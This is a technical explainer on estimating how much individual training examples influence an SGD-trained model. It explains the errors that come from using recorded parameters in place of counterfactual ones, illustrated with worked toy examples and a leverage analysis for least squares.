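# Training-data influence estimated from the recorded run: the error from unobserved counterfactual parameters

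## What a training run records and what removing an example asks

Training-data influence estimation, also known as data attribution, is the study of how much individual training examples contribute to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its basic quantity is the difference between the trained model and the counterfactual model that would have resulted from training without one example. Statisticians were already studying this question in the 1970s for linear regression, where a single outlier can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

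The question is harder for neural networks because a network reaches its final parameters through thousands or millions of small updates, each starting from where the previous one stopped. Removing an example changes one update directly and all the later ones indirectly, so the run without the example passes through different intermediate parameters. Nobody normally computes these, so estimators use the parameters from the actual run instead, which introduces an error.

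### Why people want the number

One practical use of influence estimates is finding bad data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a spam dataset with 4,147 training emails, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and ranked the emails by the estimated influence of each on its own loss. In a simulation, inspecting emails in that order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or picking at random. The procedure has since become a standard test, and *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, describes it among its benchmarks. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, deleted the images their estimator flagged and retrained the model. Test error fell by a statistically significant amount when they removed between 10 and 1,000 images from MNIST, a set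 of handwritten digits, and between 10 and 100 from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

Influence scores can also help trace a model's mistake to its source. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one indicating a child. The influence scores for one misclassified child made the cause much clearer, because the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

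Training-data attribution has gained uses with large language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the documents behind a factual statement. It finds that no method is best at all three. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds crediting and compensating data owners to these uses.

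These uses need different levels of accuracy. Someone checking labels only needs the bad examples to rank near the top of the list, but a scheme that pays rights holders in proportion to their contribution needs the values themselves to be about right. Finding flipped labels is therefore rather weak evidence that an estimator gets the counterfactual right. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, complain that researchers fell back on such indirect tests because influence estimates matched real retraining poorly, and that the tests made it hard to see which part of an estimator to improve.

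### Stochastic gradient descent and the Hessian

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Write them as one vector $\theta$ with $p$ entries. The *loss* $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$, and its *gradient* $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the vector of slopes, one per parameter, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Training moves the parameters the other way. In mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step $t$ uses a small batch $B_t$ of examples and averages their gradients:

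$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The *learning rate* $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. In the MNIST experiment above, Hara and colleagues trained on 50,000 images in batches of 64 for 20 epochs, or about 15,600 updates, and each image was used in 20 of them. Large language models often train for a single epoch, so each example appears once.

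The *Hessian* $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. If the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, and by exactly $H\delta$ if the loss is quadratic. The Hessian is therefore the natural tool for comparing two runs whose parameters differ slightly.

The Hessian $H$ is also enormous. Even Koh and Liang's small digit classifier, with 7,840 parameters, has a Hessian with 61 million entries. Most calculations only need the *Hessian-vector product* $Hv$ for a given vector $v$, which can be computed without writing down $H$. One computes the gradient, takes its inner product with $v$, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the parameters. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues explain in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that this takes computation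 of the same order as a gradient, though some practitioners assume otherwise.

### The run without the example

Call the run that took place the *recorded run*, with parameters $\theta_t$. The *counterfactual run*, as Hara and colleagues define it, starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same batches in the same order with the same learning rates. The only change is that the example $z^*$ drops out wherever it would have appeared:

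$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t\setminus\{z^*\}}\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t), \qquad \theta'_0=\theta_0$$

The *displacement* $\Delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ is the true effect of the removal on the parameters after $t$ updates. The formula still divides by the original batch size $|B_t|$, even though the sum has one fewer term. Dividing by the number of remaining examples would give each of them slightly more weight, and the comparison would then mix the effect of removing $z^*$ with the effect of that extra weight.

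In a toy case with one parameter $\theta$, each example is a number $z$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - z$. Training starts at $\theta_0=0$ and runs for two epochs with a learning rate of 0.5. Each epoch goes through the training set in two batches, {4, 2} and then {1, 3}. The removed example is 4.

| After the update on | Recorded run | 4 removed at every occurrence | 4 removed from the first update only |
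|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 2} | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| {1, 3} | 1.750 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| {4, 2} | 2.375 | 1.438 | 2.125 |
| {1, 3} | 2.188 | 1.719 | 2.063 |

In the first update, the recorded run averages the gradients −4 and −2 and moves up by 1.5. The counterfactual run keeps only the −2 but still divides by two, so it moves up by 0.5. Dividing by one would have taken it to 1.0. The second batch does not contain the removed example, but the two runs still update differently on it because they compute the gradients of the same examples at different parameter values.

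The last two columns diverge when the example appears again. Removing it at every occurrence gives a final displacement of −0.469, while removing it from the first update alone gives −0.125. The literature uses both definitions. Hara and colleagues remove the example from every batch, as do Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, remove it from one chosen step and leave any other occurrence in place, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow them in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. The two definitions coincide in single-epoch training, but over several epochs an estimate that is accurate for one can be far off for the other.

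Because few users care about the parameters themselves, Wang and colleagues define their target as a change in loss, $\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta'_T)-\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $z_{\text{test}}$ is an example held out from training. They call this the *trajectory-specific leave-one-out*. A positive value means that removing the training example would have made the model worse on the test example, so the training example was helping. Hara and colleagues convert the displacement $\Delta_T$ into a change in loss by taking its inner product with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. This step is a linear approximation, separate from any approximation of the training process.

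### What the log can hold, and what it cannot

At each step of training, the algorithm of Hara and colleagues stores the indices of the examples in the batch, the learning rate, and the current parameters. The indices and learning rate take almost no space, but a full log of the MNIST run includes about 15,600 copies of the network's parameters. Hara and colleagues also tested a version that stores and retraces only the last epoch, and it cleaned the data about as well as the full version.

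The log has no entry for $\theta'_t$ because the recorded run never computes those parameters. Shi and colleagues call them "unobservable during SGD training". In principle, anyone can compute them afterwards by running the second formula above, because the log contains the starting point, the batches and the learning rates. Deng and colleagues point out that floating-point rounding and the non-deterministic arithmetic of graphics processors affect even a direct retraining, but they find this effect small compared with the total error of the estimates.

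The exact calculation is impractical because it takes so many runs. Each example has its own counterfactual run, so a training set of $N$ examples needs $N$ further trainings. For the 50,000 MNIST images that would be 50,000 runs, and saving every step of every one would produce some 780 million copies of the network. Before an example first appears, its counterfactual run is identical to the recorded one, so the retraining can start from the saved parameters at that step. In a single epoch this halves the computation on average, which helps little when there are $N$ runs. Removing an example from a single step takes no less computation, and over several epochs it requires one run per occurrence of each example. Hara and colleagues call the exact calculation computationally demanding even for $N$ of about 100.

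Researchers do retrain without the removed examples when the scale is small enough. To check their estimator, Hara and colleagues drew 200 training examples, ran the counterfactual run for each, and repeated this for 100 random draws. This took 20,000 retrainings for each pairing of dataset and model, which was feasible because the larger of the two models was a network with two layers of eight units. Shi and colleagues did the same with 400 examples and 20 random seeds. Deng and colleagues retrained models as large as Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to obtain ground truth. The true displacement is therefore available for tiny models, or for a limited number of removals in bigger ones, but not for every example in the runs where people would most like to have it.

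### The classical influence function

There is an older way to avoid the retraining, which does not look at the training run at all. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Give the example $z^*$ slightly more or less weight and the minimum shifts slightly. The *influence function*, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into modern machine learning, is the rate of that shift. Removing an example amounts to lowering its weight by $1/n$, and the estimated change in the parameters is

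$$\hat\theta_{-z^*}-\hat\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z^*;\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. The formula needs only the final model. Its derivation sets the gradient of the average loss at $\hat\theta$ to zero, which is true at a minimum, and it inverts the Hessian, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction there. Koh and Liang secured both by assuming a strictly convex loss. That is more than the argument needs: *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) corrects the common belief that the method only works for convex losses, and shows that a strict local minimum is enough. The formula then predicts how that particular minimum moves.

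Neural networks generally don't meet even the weaker condition. They tend to have many equally good optima with flat directions between them, so $H$ may have no inverse. Practitioners also stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) identifies these as the two conceptual problems with the classical formulation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that when training stops, the parameters are usually "neither optimal nor stationary" and the formula is undefined.

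The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to the diagonal of $H$. Koh and Liang tried this on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential training points. This is encouraging, but their retraining continued for 30,000 steps from the final parameters of the first run rather than starting from scratch. Bae and colleagues examined several kinds of network and concluded that most of the mismatch with retraining from scratch arose because the influence function estimates a different quantity.

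Even at a perfect minimum, the formula depends only on the final parameters. It therefore gives two identical copies of an example the same score, even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last. Wang and colleagues consider this wrong for a model trained in one pass, where the order of the data affects the result. Hara and colleagues had already defined influence without requiring an optimum, as the displacement between the parameters of two runs, which exists at every step whether or not training has converged. They estimate it by going backwards through the saved steps, evaluating every gradient and Hessian at the recorded parameters.

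## Where recorded parameters replace the missing ones

The exact formula for the displacement shows what this estimate ignores. It is short, but nobody can evaluate it from the log, because the counterfactual parameters $\theta'_t$ appear in it twice. Hara and colleagues replace both with the recorded parameters $\theta_t$. They make one more replacement at the end, when they convert the displacement into a change in loss.

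### The exact recursion

Suppose every batch has the same size $M$, and write $g_*(\theta)=\nabla\ell(z^*;\theta)$ for the gradient of the removed example. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the batch at step $t$ contains $z^*$, and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual update is the ordinary update on the whole batch, with the removed example's share added back:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \frac{\eta_t}{M}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t) + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,g_*(\theta'_t)$$

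Subtracting the recorded update gives

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{M}\sum_{z\in B_t}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big] + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,g_*(\theta'_t)$$

The square bracket compares the gradients of the same example at two parameter values. Since the Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes, integrating it along the straight line from $\theta_t$ to $\theta'_t$ recovers the difference exactly. Let $H_t(\theta)$ be the Hessian of the average loss on batch $B_t$, and let $\bar H_t$ be its average along that line:

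$$\bar H_t = \int_0^1 H_t(\theta_t + s\Delta_t)\,ds$$

The recursion then becomes

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t\bar H_t)\,\Delta_t + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,g_*(\theta'_t), \qquad \Delta_0=0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. There is no approximation in it yet. The first term carries the existing displacement through the update, and the second adds a new push whenever the batch contains $z^*$. The push has a plus sign because training moves the parameters against the example's gradient, and removing the example undoes that move.

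*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) uses the same average, under the name "integrated Hessian", in a method for quickly updating a trained model after data is deleted. Its retrained run divides the sum of the gradients by the number of examples left in the batch, so the recursion would need an extra term.

The recursion relies on the gradient changing smoothly. Hara and colleagues assume a twice-differentiable loss, but the neural network in their accuracy test used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. If a unit switches on or off for some example in the batch between $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$, the gradient can jump, and averaging Hessians does not account for the jump. For such a network, the recursion is guaranteed to be exact only at steps where no unit switches.

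### Why the Hessian has to be an average

In the proof of their error bounds, Hara and colleagues write the difference between the two gradients using the Hessian at a single intermediate point on the line. The mean value theorem guarantees that such a point exists for a function with one output, but a gradient has one output per parameter, and each may need a different point.

With as few as two parameters, there may be no single point whose Hessian gives the exact change in the gradient. The loss $x^3/3+y^4/4$ has gradient $(x^2, y^3)$, and both entries rise by 1 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At a fraction $r$ of the way along the straight line between these points, the Hessian multiplied by the displacement is $(2r, 3r^2)$. The first entry equals 1 only at $r=0.5$ and the second only at $r\approx0.577$, so no single point on the line gives the correct change in both entries, but the average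 Hessian along the line does.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Mean Value Theorem and Taylor's Expansion in Statistics*, found that statisticians had long relied on this nonexistent theorem and still did. Patriota (2019), in *On the Mean Value Theorem for Estimating Functions*, gives several examples of the mistake, including a 1982 paper by Andersen and Gill on a standard model for survival data. Patriota also shows that the usual large-sample results still hold. They can be proved by taking the inner product of the estimating function with a fixed vector, which leaves a function with a single output, and then letting the intermediate point depend on that vector.

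The slip does little harm in Hara and colleagues' proof either. The proof requires the intermediate Hessian to lie between fixed limits and to differ from $H_t(\theta_t)$ by at most a constant times the length of the displacement. The average Hessian meets both conditions, so it can replace the Hessian at a single point without weakening the bounds.

### The three substitutions

The *gradient substitution* replaces $g_*(\theta'_t)$ with $g_*(\theta_t)$. This changes nothing the first time the example occurs, because the two runs have been identical until then and $\theta'_t=\theta_t$. The substitution can cause an error only when the example recurs in a later batch, so it causes none in single-epoch training.

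The *curvature substitution* puts $H_t(\theta_t)$ in place of $\bar H_t$. This too is harmless at the first occurrence, because there is no displacement yet to carry forward. After that it can add an error at every update, whether or not the batch contains the example, unless the loss is quadratic, which makes its Hessian constant. For the one-parameter loss $\theta^4/4$, with recorded parameter 1 and counterfactual parameter 0.5, the Hessian is 3 at the recorded value but averages 1.75 between the two, so the substitution overstates the change in the gradient by 71%. With a counterfactual parameter of 0.99, the overstatement is only 1%, so the substitution works best when the two runs stay close together.

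The *endpoint substitution* comes after the last update. It is the linear step that turns the displacement into a change in test loss, using the slope at $\theta_T$:

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta'_T)-\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)\;\approx\;\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)^\top\Delta_T$$

The predicted change in test loss can be wrong even if the displacement is exactly right. In the toy case from the previous section, where removing the example 4 moves the final parameter from 2.188 to 1.719, suppose the test example is 2. The slope at 2.188 gives a predicted fall of 0.088 in the test loss, but the loss rises by 0.022 because the parameter passes the best value, 2, and ends up further from it on the other side.

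Only some experiments can detect this last error. Hara and colleagues retrained without each example, but compared their estimate with the inner product of the slope and the true displacement. Both sides of that comparison use the slope, so it tests only the gradient and curvature substitutions. Shi and colleagues compare their estimates with the actual change in validation loss, which tests both substitutions and the last error.

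The toy case isolates the gradient substitution because its loss is quadratic with a Hessian of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and batches of two, each update halves the existing displacement, and each occurrence of the example 4 adds a quarter of that example's gradient.

| After the update on | Recorded parameter | True displacement | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 2} | 1.500 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
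| {1, 3} | 1.750 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| {4, 2} | 2.375 | −0.938 | −0.813 |
| {1, 3} | 2.188 | −0.469 | −0.406 |

The estimate is exact until the third update, when the example is used again. The recorded parameter is then 1.75, where the example's gradient is −2.25, while the counterfactual parameter is 1.25, where the gradient is −2.75. Using −2.25 instead of −2.75 underestimates the example's contribution to that update, and the final estimate falls 13% short of the true value.

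### The estimator and its backward pass

With the gradient and curvature substitutions in place, everything in the recursion comes from the log. Write $Z_t = I-\eta_tH_t(\theta_t)$ for the *propagation matrix*, which carries a small displacement through one update. If the example appears once, at step $\tau$, applying the recursion repeatedly gives Hara and colleagues' one-epoch formula:

$$\Delta_T \approx Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{\tau+1}\,\frac{\eta_\tau}{M}\,g_*(\theta_\tau)$$

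The formula starts from the push that the removal causes at step $\tau$, which is exact, and passes it through all the later updates. For an example that appears at steps $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$, they compute this effect for each occurrence and add the results:

$$\Delta_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{\tau_k+1}\,\frac{\eta_{\tau_k}}{M}\,g_*(\theta_{\tau_k})$$

Evaluating the formula from left to right in time would mean carrying a separate vector, as long as the whole parameter vector, for every training example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by going backwards. They start with a single vector $u$, the gradient of the test loss at $\theta_T$, and retrace the log from the last step to the first. At each step $t$ they do two things:

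1. For every example $z$ in the batch, they add $\frac{\eta_t}{M}u^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$ to that example's influence score.
2. They replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_t(\theta_t)u$, which takes one Hessian-vector product.

The order matters because the updates after step $t$ alter a change made at step $t$, but update $t$ itself does not. In the toy case with test example 2, $u$ starts at 0.1875 and halves at every step back. Example 4 contributes −0.053 at its second occurrence and −0.023 at its first, for a total of −0.076. Multiplying the estimated displacement of −0.406 by the slope gives the same total.

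One backward pass scores every training example for a given test loss. Hara and colleagues give its running time as the number of steps times the largest batch size times the time for one gradient, which is the same order as training the model once. They start $u$ from the average gradient over a whole validation set, so they can identify the training examples that hurt validation performance in a single pass. If the test examples are not known in advance, one can group the same factors differently. Wang and colleagues compute each training example's propagated effect on the parameters, which they call a "data value embedding". Scoring any later test example then takes only an inner product.

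A single backward pass can cover all the training examples only because of the curvature substitution. The matrices $Z_t$ depend only on the recorded run, so they are the same for every example. The exact matrices $I-\eta_t\bar H_t$ depend on $\theta'_t$ and differ for each removed example, so each example would need its own backward pass even if all the counterfactual runs were available.

### A case with two occurrences

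Shi and colleagues work through a small case to show where the multi-epoch sum goes wrong. The example appears at steps 1 and 3, and the question is how far its removal has moved the parameters by $\theta_5$. They introduce an intermediate run, written here as $\theta^{(1)}_t$, in which the example drops out of step 1 but stays in step 3. The true displacement then splits into two parts:

$$\theta'_5-\theta_5 = \big(\theta^{(1)}_5-\theta_5\big)+\big(\theta'_5-\theta^{(1)}_5\big)$$

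The first bracket is the effect of removing the example from step 1 alone, and the one-epoch formula is designed to estimate exactly that. The second is the effect of removing it from step 3 as well, in a run that has already changed. Applying the one-epoch formula to this changed run gives

$$\theta'_5-\theta^{(1)}_5 \approx \big(I-\eta_4H_4(\theta^{(1)}_4)\big)\frac{\eta_3}{M}\,g_*(\theta'_3)$$

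(Shi and colleagues omit the factor $\eta_3/M$ here, although their general formula includes it.) The log contains neither $\theta'_3$ nor $\theta^{(1)}_4$, so the estimator uses $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$. This gives the estimated effect of removing the example from step 3 alone, with step 1 unchanged. The estimator therefore adds the effects of two separate removals, each from an otherwise unchanged run, instead of estimating the effect of removing both together.

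The toy case has the same pattern, with the example 4 appearing in the first and third updates. The estimate is exact for removing the example from the first update alone, which changes the parameter by −0.125. Removing it from the third update as well changes the parameter by a further −0.344, but the estimator adds −0.281, the effect of removing it from the third update alone.

Even the formula with the unobservable parameters is not quite exact, although Shi and colleagues write it with an equals sign. An exact formula would use the Hessian averaged between $\theta^{(1)}_4$ and $\theta'_4$, so a small curvature error would remain unless the loss is quadratic.

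The error comes from computing the pushes and the matrices at the parameters of the recorded run rather than the counterfactual one. Shi and colleagues blame the bias on treating epochs as independent and "simply" summing their effects. But applying the exact recursion repeatedly also gives a sum over occurrences, with one propagated push for each. Their own accumulative estimate, which corrects the gradient substitution to first order, is such a sum too.

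### The estimate as a derivative

So far the recorded parameters have looked like a stopgap for unavailable ones. There is another way to arrive at the same estimate, in which they are the correct parameters to use. Instead of removing the example, give it the weight $1-\varepsilon$ in every batch where it appears:

$$\theta_{t+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_t(\varepsilon) - \frac{\eta_t}{M}\Big[\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,a_t\,g_*(\theta_t(\varepsilon))\Big]$$

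At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the recorded run, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it is the counterfactual run. In between lies a continuous family of runs in which the example counts for less and less. Let $D_t(\varepsilon)$ be the derivative of $\theta_t(\varepsilon)$ with respect to $\varepsilon$. Differentiating the update gives

$$D_{t+1}(\varepsilon) = \big(I-\eta_tH_t(\theta_t(\varepsilon))\big)D_t(\varepsilon) + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\Big[g_*(\theta_t(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,H_*(\theta_t(\varepsilon))\,D_t(\varepsilon)\Big]$$

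where $H_*$ is the Hessian of the removed example's own loss. At $\varepsilon=0$ the last term vanishes and $\theta_t(0)$ is simply $\theta_t$, which leaves

$$D_{t+1}(0) = Z_t\,D_t(0) + a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,g_*(\theta_t)$$

Hara and colleagues' estimator uses this recursion, so their first-order estimate of the displacement is exactly the derivative of the final parameters at $\varepsilon=0$. Wang and colleagues derive the formula this way for an example removed from a single step. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, derive it this way for text that recurs in many batches, and their proof includes the term that vanishes at $\varepsilon=0$.

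The toy case is simple enough to write out the whole family of runs. The final parameter is

$$\theta_4(\varepsilon) = 2.1875 - 0.40625\,\varepsilon - 0.0625\,\varepsilon^2$$

The coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is the first-order estimate, −0.406, and the error is the $\varepsilon^2$ term. This term makes up 13% of the true change at full removal, but would make up only about 0.15% if the example's weight were lowered by 1%. The derivative is very accurate for small changes in weight, and the error comes from extrapolating it to full removal.

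A similar statement holds for any smooth loss. The true displacement is the average of the derivative over the whole family of runs:

$$\Delta_T = \int_0^1 D_T(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The estimate has to use the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ for the entire interval, because the run at $\varepsilon=0$ is the only one in the family that was recorded. This derivative depends only on the parameters of that run, so the log is enough to compute it exactly, apart from rounding.

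The two derivations give the same estimate, and so the same error. Comparing the updates one by one shows where the error enters and suggests what a better method could correct. Varying the weight shows that the estimate is exact for a tiny change in the example's weight. It also explains why removing an example from a single step is easier to estimate, since $\varepsilon$ then enters only one update. For a quadratic loss, the final parameters then change linearly with $\varepsilon$, so the derivative gives the exact effect of removal.

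Liu and Yang warn that the estimated parameters may be inaccurate for full removal even when the derivative is well behaved. They expect this particularly for tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) with large gradients. This fits the derivation, since a larger gradient pushes the two runs further apart, and the curvature can change more between them.

They also connect the derivative to the classical influence function. Suppose training has settled at a strict minimum, every batch contains the whole dataset of $n$ examples, and the learning rate is constant and small enough. All the propagation matrices are then the same, and the sum over occurrences becomes a geometric series:

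$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k\,\frac{\eta}{n}\,g_* = \frac1n H^{-1}g_*$$

The right-hand side is Koh and Liang's formula. The two methods differentiate different training processes, but both use the derivative at an example's current weight to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

Several papers call this approach *unrolled differentiation* because it differentiates through the whole sequence of updates. Their sign conventions differ. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), removal corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1$, so the estimated displacement is minus the derivative. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls the derivative itself the "unrolled differentiation response" and does not extend it to removal.

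*RL-IF* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from data that it generates by acting. Removing a sample changes the later parameters, and the changed model then generates different data, so the log lacks the counterfactual run's training data as well as its parameters. The derivative therefore has two parts, one for the effect on the updates and one for the effect on the data the model generates.

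## Removing an example that is used many times

Training for many epochs uses the removed example many times, and the gradient substitution can introduce an error each time. A quadratic loss again isolates this error.

### Four numbers

A simple case has the training set 0, 0, 0, 4 and a single parameter $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ on each number $x$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Every batch contains all four numbers, so the removed example, 4, is used in every update.

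Each step of the recorded run moves the parameter half the remaining distance to the mean, which is 1. The other three examples have zero gradient at the start, so the counterfactual run, which omits the 4, stays at 0. The true displacement is therefore the negative of the recorded parameter.

| After update | Recorded parameter | True displacement | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | −0.5000 | −0.5000 |
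| 2 | 0.7500 | −0.7500 | −0.6875 |
| 3 | 0.8750 | −0.8750 | −0.7500 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | −0.9375 | −0.7656 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | −0.75 |

At each update, the first-order estimate halves its previous value and adds an eighth of the gradient for the example with value 4. In the counterfactual run, that gradient is always −4 because the parameter stays at 0. The estimate instead uses the gradient from the recorded run, which shrinks in magnitude from −4 towards −3 as the parameter approaches 1. The estimate goes slightly past −0.75 and then settles back to it. The true value is −1, and training for longer does not close the gap.

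*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) gives another way to see where −0.75 comes from. It shows that, to first order, deleting a training point has the same effect as changing its target to the model's current prediction. Here this means replacing the 4 with a 1. The mean of 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.25, which is 0.75 below the original mean. The estimated parameter stays above 0 because the first-order estimate keeps a fourth number in the dataset.

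### The accumulative estimate

The log doesn't contain the removed example's gradient at $\theta'_t$, but it does contain enough to approximate it. Write $H_*$ for the Hessian of the removed example's own loss. A first-order expansion around the recorded parameters gives

$$g_*(\theta'_t)\approx g_*(\theta_t)+H_*(\theta_t)\,\Delta_t$$

The true $\Delta_t$ is unknown, but the recursion already carries an estimate of it from the previous step. Using that estimate gives the *accumulative estimate* of Shi and colleagues:

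$$\Delta_{t+1}\approx\Big(Z_t+a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}H_*(\theta_t)\Big)\Delta_t+a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,g_*(\theta_t)$$

The only difference from the first-order recursion is the term $\frac{\eta_t}{M}H_*$, which is added to the propagation matrix whenever the batch contains the removed example. This term has no effect at the first occurrence because the displacement is still zero.

The propagation matrix $Z_t=I-\eta_tH_t$ contains the average Hessian of the whole batch, including the removed example. The extra term adds back that example's share, leaving only the Hessians of the examples that the counterfactual run uses. Without this term, as in the first-order estimate, the removed example still acts on the displacement and usually pulls the two runs back together.

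In the four-number case, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The push from the 4 is the same as before, so the estimate becomes:

- after update 1: 0.125 × (−4) = −0.5
- after update 2: 0.625 × (−0.5) + 0.125 × (−3.5) = −0.75
- after update 3: 0.625 × (−0.75) + 0.125 × (−3.25) = −0.875
- after update 4: 0.625 × (−0.875) + 0.125 × (−3.125) = −0.9375

These displacements are exact, as they are for any quadratic loss, with any number of parameters and any sequence of batches. The gradient of a quadratic changes linearly with the parameters, so the expansion of $g_*$ has no remainder, and the Hessian is constant, so the curvature substitution introduces no error. The recursion is therefore the exact one from the previous section, and it also gives the correct result in the earlier mini-batch example.

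For other losses, two errors remain. The expansion of $g_*$ leaves a remainder at each occurrence after the first, and the curvature substitution still introduces an error at every update after the first occurrence. Both errors are roughly proportional to the square of the displacement. The accumulative estimate is generally not accurate to a higher order than the first-order one. The displacement is proportional to the example's share of the batch, $1/M$, and the correction multiplies it by another $1/M$, so the correction is of the same order as the curvature error that it leaves in place. How much the correction helps depends on whether it is larger than the curvature error. Shi and colleagues find that it usually lowers the error in small neural networks.

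### Leverage

The four-number case generalises to least-squares regression. Example $i$ has a feature vector $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, with loss $\tfrac12(x_i^\top\theta-y_i)^2$. Let $A=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which is $n$ times the Hessian of the average loss, and assume that $A$ is invertible. Training uses full batches and a small constant learning rate until it reaches the minimum $\hat\theta$. The removed example has features $x_*$ and residual $r=y_*-x_*^\top\hat\theta$, so the gradient of its loss at $\hat\theta$ is $g_*=-r\,x_*$.

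The first-order estimate tends to the classical influence function, by the geometric series in the previous section. In the present notation this is $A^{-1}g_*$. To find the true displacement, set $\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t$ in the accumulative recursion, which is exact here:

$$(A-x_*x_*^\top)\,\Delta=g_*$$

The two answers differ only in the matrix. True removal takes the example out of $A$, while the influence function leaves it in. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

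$$(A-x_*x_*^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}+\frac{A^{-1}x_*x_*^\top A^{-1}}{1-h},\qquad h=x_*^\top A^{-1}x_*$$

Now multiply both sides by $g_*=-r\,x_*$. In the last term, $x_*^\top A^{-1}g_*=-rh$, so that term is $\frac{h}{1-h}A^{-1}g_*$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\Delta=\Big(1+\frac{h}{1-h}\Big)A^{-1}g_*=\frac{1}{1-h}\,A^{-1}g_*$$

The number $h$ is the example's *leverage*. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the model's prediction for the example moves when the example's own target rises by one unit. Estimating a mean is the special case in which every feature equals 1. With four numbers, $A=4$ and $h=1/4$, because raising one of them by 1 raises the mean by a quarter. The factor is $1/(1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac43$, and $-0.75\times\tfrac43=-1$, the correct change in the mean.

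In least squares, the first-order estimate has the correct direction but only $1-h$ times the correct length. The whole shortfall comes from the gradient substitution. When the example is removed, the model is no longer fitted to it, so its residual grows from $r$ to $r/(1-h)$ and its gradient grows by the same factor. In the four-number case, the residual grows from 3 to 4.

The formula also shows how the error builds up as the example loses weight. If its weight falls to $1-\varepsilon$, the parameters move by $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon h}A^{-1}g_*$. In the four-number case, the rate of change is 0.75 at full weight and 1.33 at zero weight. Its average over the whole path is 1, the size of the true displacement.

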